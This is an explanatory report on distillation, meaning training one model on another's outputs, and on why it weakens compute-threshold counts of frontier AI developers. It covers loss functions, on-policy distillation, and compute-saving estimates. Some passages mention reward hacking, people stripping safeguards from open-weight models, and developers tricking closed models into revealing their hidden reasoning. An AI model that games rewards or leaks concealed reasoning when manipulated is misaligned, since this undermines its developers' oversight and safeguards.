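# Distillation from frontier AI models and the limits of counting developers by training compute

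## Counting frontier developers by training compute

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and few organisations can afford that. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and change the model. Models released this way are usually called open-weight models.

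A near-frontier model is one whose measured capabilities trail those of the best available model by months rather than years. To estimate how many organisations could publish the weights of such a model, governments and researchers usually count the models, or the developers, that exceed some very large threshold of training compute. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, makes that count less reliable because a developer who uses it may get close to the frontier with less compute than the threshold.

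The organisations that published strong models in 2026 are a mixed group. In July the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which then ranked third on the tests of the evaluator Artificial Analysis, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). By late November it had also released Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Both outlets are Chinese state media. In September Xiaomi, a maker of consumer electronics and electric cars, had the best open-weight score, which Franzen (2026) called a surprising upset in *'Better than DeepSeek'*. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* covers two October releases from American firms.

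All of them trail the best closed models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models lagged the frontier by three to six months, and suggests the lag could grow to nine months.

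### Why one release is enough

A company that serves its model through an API, the paid interface through which outside programs send prompts and receive outputs, can ban a user, tighten a safeguard or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can do none of this. Anyone with the weights can copy the model, remove its safeguards and share it without the developer knowing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore treats open-weight release as irreversible.

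Suppose the leading developers agreed to hold back the weights of any model above a certain skill at, say, finding security holes in software. The agreement would work only while every organisation able to publish such a model joined it and kept to it. Game theorists call this a weakest-link game. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025), following the economist Jack Hirshleifer, defines it as a game in which the lowest contribution sets the outcome for everybody. Here the contribution is restraint, so if a single developer shows none, the others' restraint achieves very little.

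That developer need not be reckless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's "unilateralist's curse" to AI companies. When well-meaning actors judge separately and with imperfect knowledge whether a step is safe, the chance that at least one of them misjudges it rises with their number. As a toy example, if each of n developers has an independent 5% chance of publishing a given kind of model within a year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 23% for five developers and 64% for twenty.

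Real developers are not independent. They watch each other's releases, and several answer to the same government. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a proposal from China's commerce ministry that would require approval before companies share frontier models abroad. Such a rule could restrain many developers at once, although under the draft, open-source technologies would be approved automatically. Competition can instead push developers toward release, since each release makes it harder for the next company to hold back.

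Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts the same concern into a small model. When a laboratory withholds a model, other actors look for a substitute. They might develop their own, steal one, distil one or wait for a competitor to publish. Commey gives each route j a constant rate λ_j, the chance per unit of time that it succeeds. If the routes are independent, the rates add up, and the expected wait is

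1 / (λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_k).

His baseline rate for sophisticated adversaries is 0.95 a year, which implies a wait of about 1.05 years. Adding one more potential releaser with a rate of 0.5 shortens the wait to about eight months. The 0.95 is a modelling choice and the 0.5 is an illustration, so neither is evidence about the world. The formula does show that each extra route shortens the delay gained by withholding.

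This doesn't settle whether open release is bad. Commey points out that withholding a model can hurt ordinary defenders more than well-funded attackers if the attackers find substitutes faster, and in his simulations the best policy changes with the assumptions. But both sides need to know how many developers could release a model, because that number determines whether withholding achieves anything.

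### Why compute became the yardstick

Nobody can directly observe which organisations are able to build a near-frontier model, so analysts use training compute as a proxy. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). This unit is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a chip.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give a worked example using the Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one chip completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, and reaching 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 5,300 chips running for ten weeks. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely sustain their rated speed. The figures 10^25 and 10^26 recur in the debate because EU law and the Biden administration's rules used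 them as compute thresholds, fixed amounts above which extra duties apply.

Heim and Koessler's paper is the standard statement of the case for this yardstick. It starts from scaling laws, the observed regularity that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. The other advantages are practical:

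- Developers can work out the figure from the planned size of the model and its data before training begins, whereas a capability test has to wait for a model to exist.
- Outsiders can check it. A cloud provider knows how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or the data.
- It is hard to game. A company might depress its score on one benchmark to escape a rule and lose little, but cutting compute generally makes the whole model worse.
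- It follows money. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million and of a 10^26 run at about $70 million, on what they call an optimistic rental price and without staff or experiments. A high threshold therefore spares small firms.

They acknowledged that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk", because compute correlates only loosely with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk. They wanted regulators to use it as an initial filter and then properly evaluate the models it caught. Compute does that modest job fairly well. An evaluation can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but a capable model that the filter misses is never evaluated. A count of frontier developers that uses the same threshold can therefore miss the developers of capable models.

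### How many models pass the thresholds

The most detailed public forecast comes from Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They started by projecting the total computing power that the world will devote to AI. To estimate its yearly growth, they took a weighted average of 6.3 times, from historical data, and 3.4 times, from an outside forecast. They gave the outside forecast three times the weight, which produced a figure of about 4.1. They then assumed that 40% of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that.

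The last step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. Kumar and Manning used data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023, kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. The division was consistent from year to year. Models within a factor of ten of the year's largest run used about 90% of all training compute, and those in the next factor of ten used most of the rest. Kumar and Manning extended this pattern to future years, drew models at random until each size band had used up its share, and repeated the process a thousand times.

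The table gives their median results, with the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile in brackets. The two middle columns are running totals. The last column counts only models released in that year.

| Year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
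| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

More models exceed a fixed threshold every year, because training compute is growing across the field. The count in the last column barely changes, because its threshold rises with the largest training run. That column is the relevant one for who could publish a near-frontier model, and it gives a range of 6 to 35 models a year, with a median of about 15.

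Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020–2023 and found every observed count inside their 90% intervals, but they also used data from those years to set the method's parameters, which makes the check less convincing. The database includes only notable models, such as those that are highly cited, expensive or widely used, so the counts tend to be too low. The undercount is smaller near the frontier, where few models go unnoticed.

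Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts around 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Kumar and Manning's median for nearly the same date is 24. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because both teams extrapolated from the same database. Epoch AI also projects the number of models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute in 2030, with 11 in its central scenario, 3 in its conservative one and 56 in its aggressive one. This range suggests that nobody can forecast concentration at the top with much confidence.

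### Models and developers

These are counts of models, but an agreement to hold back would be among developers, and there are far fewer developers than models. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 models from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33. At that ratio, 15 models a year would come from five or six developers. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the list covers more than two years and a developer releases fewer models in a single year.

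Kumar and Manning's method assumes what share of each year's training compute the largest run takes, which limits how many developers can train at that scale. If the share is half, at most two can, and if it is 5%, at most twenty can. They drew the share from between those values and leaned towards the lower end for 2025 to 2028, because they expected more companies to join the leaders. The number of developers at the top is therefore partly an assumption of the forecast, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a finding.

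Passing a fixed compute threshold is also a poor sign that a developer is near the frontier. Epoch AI's list includes both Inflection-2, trained with 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and xAI's Grok-3, which used 46 times as much. None of the 33 entries is from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose reasoning model R1 drew worldwide attention in January 2025, or from Moonshot or Xiaomi. The list's age may explain why Moonshot and Xiaomi are missing, but it can hardly explain why DeepSeek is.

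When companies do not disclose their training compute, Epoch AI often infers it from benchmark scores, on the reasoning that models with similar scores probably used similar amounts. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method overestimates compute for unusually efficient models such as DeepSeek-V2, for which it gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Part of the evidence on who has large amounts of compute therefore rests on the assumption that capability and compute go together.

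### What distillation puts in doubt

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, they train it on an enormous amount of text. This takes most of the compute and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but unpolished output. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to predict example answers that the developer supplies. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of attempts that score well.

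Distillation now usually means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The simplest version is supervised fine-tuning on example answers written by the teacher. In the older and narrower sense, called knowledge distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. For a language model, this is the probability it assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces this method to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. Commercial APIs do not expose enough information for strict distillation, so a company that learns from a rival's closed model is nearly always distilling in the looser sense.

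Counting frontier developers by training compute means assuming that a developer below the threshold is far from the frontier. Heim and Koessler had a good reason to think so, because for a given architecture and training algorithm, less compute means a weaker model. But a model distilled from another developer's model also benefits from that developer's computation. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) uses the term "adjusted compute" for the amount a developer would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch. With distillation, adjusted compute can exceed the compute the student's developer actually used, but the count includes only the compute actually used.

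How analysts measure compute may widen the gap. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. This would exclude the compute used to fine-tune a model on a teacher's answers. But they also cited estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

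A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation is in mainstream industrial use in China, but noted that it cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that distillation cannot directly push the frontier forward because it needs an existing teacher model. A potential releaser, though, only needs to be a few months behind the frontier.

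## How a model is trained on another model's outputs

### The original method

Distillation began as a way to shrink models. Engineers often got their best results from ensembles, groups of separately trained networks whose predictions they averaged, but running an ensemble for many users cost too much. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small network to reproduce the predictions of a large network or an ensemble.

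"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" points out that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers carry information. A network that sees a picture of a BMW may give "garbage truck" only a tiny probability, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for "carrot". The ratio reflects what the network has learned about which things resemble each other, which the label "BMW" alone doesn't contain.

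A network computes a raw score z_i, called a logit, for each option i and converts the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so that the small ones become large enough to affect training. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the student is trained to minimise

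L = w · H(y, q at temperature 1) + (1 − w) · T² · KL(p ‖ q, both at temperature T)

- H is the cross-entropy on the true label y: minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct option.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_i · ln(p_i / q_i). It is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's and grows as they move apart.
- T² corrects for a side effect of temperature. The gradients of the KL term shrink in proportion to 1/T², so without this factor a higher temperature would quietly reduce the teacher's influence.
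- w sets the balance. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the true label than on the teacher.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and a training text reads "The cat slept on the mat". After "on the", the teacher's logits for "mat", "sofa" and "moon" are 5, 3 and 0, and the student's are 2, 0 and 1.

| Token | Teacher, T = 1 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 2 |
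|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.876 | 0.665 | 0.690 | 0.506 |
| sofa | 0.119 | 0.090 | 0.254 | 0.186 |
| moon | 0.006 | 0.245 | 0.057 | 0.307 |

The true-label term is −ln(0.665), or 0.41. The divergence at temperature 2 is 0.196, and multiplying it by T² = 4 gives 0.78. With w = 0.1, the total loss is about 0.74.

The true-label term raises the student's probability for "mat" and lowers it for "sofa" and "moon", because the training text contains neither. The teacher's term raises the probability for both "mat" and "sofa" and lowers it only for "moon", so the student also learns from a sentence about a mat that cats sleep on sofas.

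Hinton and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. A small network trained only on the labels made 146 errors on the test set, and the large network made 67. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every image of a 3 from the small network's training examples. The small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they corrected one bias setting. It had learned about the digit only from the probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

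### What an API leaves out

Computing the teacher's term requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the text. An ordinary API returns only the text, so in the example above, a developer would receive the word "mat" but not the probabilities the teacher gave to "sofa" and "moon".

A developer could estimate the probabilities at one position by repeating the request many times. Out of 1,000 replies, about 876 would have "mat" at that position and 119 would have "sofa". But an answer can have several thousand positions, and sampled answers soon diverge, so the developer sees only one token at most positions.

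Training on the teacher's text still moves the student towards the teacher. Nathan Lambert explains why in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training. The cross-entropy between teacher and student equals the teacher's own entropy plus the divergence KL(p ‖ q), where p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's. Training the student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the divergence. Text sampled from the teacher gives a noisy estimate of the cross-entropy. In practice, this method is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, which *SODA* (2026) calls black-box distillation.

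### From prompts to a trained student

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) built an open pipeline of this kind and ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on it. To test each design choice, they generated 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same model of about 7 billion parameters on them, and compared scores in maths, coding and science. The pipeline runs roughly as follows.

1. Collect prompts. The team tried 27 sources of coding questions, 21 of maths and 14 of science, including web forums, programming contests, chemistry textbooks and questions that a model had made up. Taking questions from the best one or two sources worked better than mixing eight or sixteen.
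2. Filter the prompts. Selecting questions by difficulty, as rated by a language model, or by the length of a model's response beat the standard filters for pre-training text.
3. Obtain answers. The teacher writes out its reasoning and then an answer. Asking for several answers to each question enlarged the dataset at least sixteenfold, and the larger dataset produced much better students.
4. Filter the answers. The team tried several ways of removing bad ones, such as having a model check them or keeping only the majority answer. None of them improved the student significantly.
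5. Train the student to predict the teacher's text, token by token. The final dataset had 1.2 million examples.

In one study, the best teacher was QwQ-32B, a fairly small reasoning model from Alibaba. It taught better than DeepSeek-R1 even though it scored lower on the target tests. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* reports that teams building fully open models have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers. Access to the best closed model therefore doesn't guarantee the best student, and a developer may do as well with a model whose weights anyone can download.

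According to Lambert, these datasets usually have about a million prompts, which are now often harder to get than the answers. Developers use the data in supervised fine-tuning or slightly earlier, in mid-training, a stage after pre-training that adds knowledge of particular fields. Lambert does not find the distinction between the two stages helpful here, because in both the student learns to predict the next token of the teacher's text.

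### Why reasoning traces matter

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that a reasoning model writes before its answer. If the prompt is 17 × 24 and the student is trained only on the answer, 408, it learns one fact about one multiplication. The trace might read "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, together 408". Each of those steps is a training target, and the student can reuse the steps on other numbers. On a hard problem, a student trained only on the answer has to work out the whole method itself.

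Stanford's Alpaca dataset, from 2023, has 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 190 tokens per prompt, according to Lambert's lecture. The final OpenThoughts dataset has about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt. Most of the increase is presumably reasoning.

Lambert thinks data from a reasoning model would be very hard to train on without its reasoning traces. Closed APIs have stopped returning these traces, so developers now use open-weight models as teachers more often or try to trick closed models into revealing their reasoning.

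### Cleaning data, writing tasks and grading

A teacher model can do more than write answers for the student to copy. Interconnects describes most distillation as rather benign work in which developers use many tokens from a strong model to process and refine data they already have. Several models could do this job, though one tends to be best at it.

Teacher models also write tasks, for example by turning a textbook chapter into exam questions or producing variations on a few human-written examples. The developer can then use these questions in reinforcement learning. One of the two best sources of science questions that Guha and colleagues tested was a set that a model had extracted from organic chemistry textbooks.

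The teacher can also judge the student's work. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) describes teachers that rank a student's answers, and one method in which the teacher repairs the student's faulty code using the error messages the code produced. Using a model as the judge appeals largely because it is cheaper. Lambert's lecture estimates that a human preference judgement costs from $1 to more than $10 per prompt, while a model's costs less than a cent.

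Commentators disagree about how much a model gains when a rival's model grades its answers. Anthropic has alleged that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against rubrics, in effect using it as the source of reward for reinforcement learning. The analyst Ben Thompson has argued that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning and matters more as a result. Lambert disagrees, saying that Chinese developers cannot afford to use the strongest models this way and that graders are too messy to give a large gain. He offers no cost figures, but the scale of the alleged use supports him. Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, across several kinds of task, while a research team at Xiaomi needed about that many attempts to train one skill into one mid-sized model.

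### When the teacher scores the student's own text

A student trained only on finished teacher text learns to predict each token from text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. This weakness is worst in long answers.

*On-Policy Distillation*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, compares training on another model's outputs to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The moves are superb, but they occur in positions that a beginner rarely reaches. After one early mistake, the student is in a position the examples never covered and is likely to make another. Lambert's lecture cites a finding from research on imitation that total error can grow with the square of the sequence length when a learner only watches an expert, but in proportion to the length when the expert corrects the learner's own moves. If a task becomes ten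 times longer, the error can therefore grow up to a hundredfold in the first case, compared with tenfold in the second. Lambert treats this as an analogy, because a language model's errors are differences in probability rather than right or wrong moves.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, applied the remedy to language models. The version now in common use has four steps:

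1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes, for each token, the probability that it would have written that token at that point. Reading takes a single pass through the model, so it costs much less than writing.
3. Each token receives the score ln p(token) − ln q(token), where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

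In the earlier example, a student that wrote "moon" would receive a score of ln(0.006 / 0.245), or about −3.7, for that token. For "mat" it would receive about +0.3. On average, training on these scores reduces the divergence KL(q ‖ p), whereas the 2015 method reduces it in the opposite direction, KL(p ‖ q). The scores penalize the student for things it tends to write and the teacher would not. The student is penalized little for ignoring some of the teacher's alternatives, so it tends to settle on one good way of answering.

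In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores answers the student writes. Agarwal and colleagues point out that those answers must already be passable for the scoring to be useful, so developers run this step after supervised fine-tuning.

### Most of these teachers are the developer's own

In 2026, the developers of several leading open-weight models began using on-policy distillation, mostly with many teachers. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used at Xiaomi. The developer first fine-tunes a base model on a broad mix of examples. It then makes several copies of the fine-tuned model and trains each by reinforcement learning in a single field, such as maths, coding or following instructions. These specialists become the teachers, and a fresh copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the student. For each prompt, the specialist in the prompt's field scores what the student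 writes.

In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the student closed 91% to 95% of the gap to the specialist in each of three fields. Xiaomi also used the method on MiMo-V2-Flash, a model ten times larger. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained in a similar way, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that learned from seven specialists.

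The word "distillation" in a Chinese developer's technical report is therefore weak evidence of copying, since the teacher may be the developer's own model. But some training runs use both the developer's own models and another developer's as teachers. In the 30-billion-parameter test, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the model partly on answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, before creating any specialists.

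Ma and colleagues also tried replacing their maths specialist with an outside teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which is much larger and stronger. The student's score on the 2026 edition of AIME, an American maths competition, fell from 65% to 52%, below the 54% it had before any distillation. A second variant, which compared the models on the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position instead of only the token the student wrote, scored below 1%. The initial divergence between student and teacher was about five times larger than with the original specialist, and they attribute the failure to this gap. One experiment with one outside teacher cannot show that strong outside teachers always fail, but *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* similarly finds that the method works when the two models have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher has something new to offer.

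### Why the method favours open-weight teachers

On-policy distillation needs less information than the 2015 method. Motif 3's developers used a single number per token, the teacher's log-probability for the token the student had written. An API that returns only text does not supply that number, but a developer who has downloaded the teacher's weights can compute it for any text.

A second obstacle is the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Models from different families cut text differently, so their probabilities can't be matched token by token. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that moves through both versions of the text until they reach a common boundary. If the student has "un", "believ", "able" and the teacher has "unbeliev", "able", the first shared piece is "unbeliev". The program takes the teacher's log-probability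 for that piece and divides it among the student's tokens, with larger shares for tokens to which the student assigned lower probability. With Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as teacher and a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as student, the student's average score over six tests rose from 35.1 to 40.7.

The fix only partly solves the problem. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), which used a different method, a student with a tokenizer similar to the teacher's improved on both benchmarks, while Google's Gemma, whose tokenizer differs more, improved on only one. Both methods also need the teacher's probabilities, so they allow a wider choice of open-weight teachers but still exclude closed ones.

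*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for closed models that uses only the teacher's text. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, while the student learns to write answers that the discriminator scores as highly as the teacher's. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, a 14-billion-parameter student became comparable to it on a set of chat prompts, as judged by GPT-4o. However, Thinking Machines cites earlier research in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy, and a judge that compares the quality of chat replies could miss that difference.

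### What the student must do for itself

Imitation and reinforcement learning need different kinds of data. For imitation, a developer can buy a teacher's answers, store them and train any number of students on them. In reinforcement learning, the student has to generate its own attempts, because training adjusts how likely it is to produce each one. Another model's attempts show little about which of the student's tendencies to strengthen.

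Reinforcement learning also gives the student less feedback than imitation does. A student that imitates has a target at every token. In reinforcement learning, it usually gets one score per attempt, perhaps after thousands of tokens, and the score does not show where the mistake was.

So the student needs a great many attempts, and the developer pays for the computing. According to Interconnects, generating attempts takes up most of the compute used in reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues, for example, trained their software specialist on about 150,000 attempts, each with up to 50 rounds of interaction and up to 65,536 tokens. That allows for a total of nearly 10 billion tokens, about as many as in the whole OpenThoughts dataset, for one skill in a research model. They discarded each attempt after using it for a single update.

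The developer also has to supply an environment for the attempts. For a coding task, this includes a working copy of some software, a problem to fix in it and tests that check whether the fix is correct. Beren, a blogger at the AI company Zyphra, considers these environments a more serious bottleneck than access to a teacher. They must be varied, have reliable checks and resist reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. Ma and colleagues used a public set of environments for their software specialist, but a developer that wants to match frontier models in a new field will probably have to build its own.

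Distilled data makes reinforcement learning easier to start. Suppose the student tries each problem eight times. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in eight is about 8%, and a set of eight failures teaches it almost nothing. If imitation first raises the success rate to 20%, that chance rises to 83%. Beren accepts that this helps but denies that it is necessary, because DeepSeek's R1 paper described a base model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently and with somewhat odd results. He concludes that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese developers much. Beren says Zyphra also distils from other models, so he has first-hand knowledge of the practice and a stake in how people see it.

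Lambert similarly calls fine-tuning on a teacher's answers the start of a "long, strenuous process", and expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of the final performance. He makes an exception for fields new to a developer, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead and a first batch of their answers would be very useful. Neither he nor Beren has measured how much of a finished model's ability comes from each stage.

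Using specialist models as teachers still requires spending on reinforcement learning. Xiaomi had to train each specialist in its pipeline separately with reinforcement learning, and pay for all of that training, before the student model could learn from them.

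## How much training compute distillation saves

### The first imitations copied style

In early 2023 several research teams fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models came close to ChatGPT. The developers of Vicuna, one of these models, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. If that had been right, a developer could have acquired most of a leading model's ability with a tiny fraction of the compute.

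Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested the claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitations of ChatGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two versions of Meta's LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which. The workers judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

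On benchmarks, however, training on the conversations improved none of the scores that the team measured and lowered some. The table shows the scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

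The crowd workers had mostly responded to style. After training on 150 million tokens, an imitation model gave answers that sounded like ChatGPT's but were less factual. It used a list in 81% of the cases where ChatGPT did, up from 13% for the base model, and took an authoritative tone in 98% of its answers, up from 57%.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a language model gets its knowledge from pre-training, and that fine-tuning on perhaps a thousandth as much data mainly teaches it how to present what it knows. Using a larger base model raised the scores far more than adding conversations did. But imitation did work on a narrow target. Fine-tuning on the 6,000 answers in the last row of the table closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger base model and ChatGPT.

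### What reasoning traces changed

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. Four were built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two on Meta's Llama. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the project, reports a training set of 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each. The total is 4.3 billion tokens, nearly thirty times as many as in the largest of the 2023 imitations. For the roughly 600,000 examples that involved reasoning, DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 answer each question several times and kept only the correct answers. It then fine-tuned each small model on the whole set for two or three passes.

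Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists the Qwen students' scores on three tests: AIME, an American maths competition; MATH, a set of competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table below adds DeepSeek-V3, a chat model made from the same base model as R1 but without the long reasoning. It also gives a rough estimate of each model's pre-training compute, based on the standard rule that training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

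| Model | Parameters (billions) | Pre-training compute (10^24 FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 | 3.3 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 3.3 | 39.2% | 90.2% | 59.1% |
| Student, 32B | 32 | 3.5 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 | 1.5 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 | 0.8 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 | 0.2 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

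For R1 and DeepSeek-V3, the table counts only the parameters used for each token, out of 671 billion in total. The compute figures for the two smallest students are too low because DeepSeek started them from versions of Qwen2.5 with extra training in maths. That training also raises their maths scores relative to those of the larger students.

The 14-billion-parameter student matched DeepSeek-V3 on GPQA with less than half the pre-training compute, and beat it by 30 points on AIME. Even the smallest student scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On GPQA, however, the 7-billion-parameter student fell ten points short of DeepSeek-V3, and the smallest did only somewhat better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

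Epoch AI says the students learned from R1's full probability distribution. But *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary fine-tuning on text R1 generated, so a developer with such text can do the same thing without the teacher's probabilities.

The R1 students' results are fairly consistent with the 2023 result. DeepSeek's examples contained the working as well as the conclusion, so the students could learn a method. The base models were also much better, which Gudibande and colleagues had said would be necessary. The students did best on the subjects their training data covered. By token count, maths and code made up about 92% of DeepSeek's examples, while the science category made up about 1%. That is closer to the narrow imitation that worked in 2023 than to the broad imitation that failed. None of these three tests shows that fine-tuning on traces gives a small model facts that its base model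 lacks.

Some of the gain comes from longer answers. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 62% with an average of 8,793 tokens of thinking, while GPT-4o solved 25% with 711 tokens. A student trained on R1's traces also tends to write at length, so each run uses more compute, which offsets some of the compute saved in training.

### From test scores to a compute saving

One can estimate the compute saving from scores like these by comparing the students' pre-training compute with what an ordinary model would need to reach the same scores. The saving depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI found that the students needed several times less pre-training compute for their GPQA scores and multiple orders of magnitude less for their MATH scores.

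The MATH figure is the less reliable of the two as a guide to general ability, because about half of DeepSeek's examples were maths problems and MATH had become too easy to separate strong models well. R1 and the 7-billion-parameter student score less than five points apart on MATH but 24 points apart on AIME. Epoch AI also distrusted the size of the difference between the two tests, and looked for distilled models that had kept around 95% of their teacher's performance across many fields. It found two such models and called the evidence "shoddy".

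The first is Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the data and training steps as well as the weights. Epoch AI says Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its training included distillation and many other techniques, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

*Olmo 3* (2025) makes a weaker claim, that its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model was "narrowing the gap" to Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size. For the smaller versions, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) puts the training compute of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP and that of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 at 17.3 × 10^23, nearly seven times as much. The Olmo base model scored 54.6 on a group of maths tests, against 67.2 for Qwen, and 30.9 on code, against 46.2. These scores show that training on a sixth as many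 tokens left the developers with a weaker model to start from. They were measured before the later training that includes distillation, so they don't show how much of the difference distillation made up.

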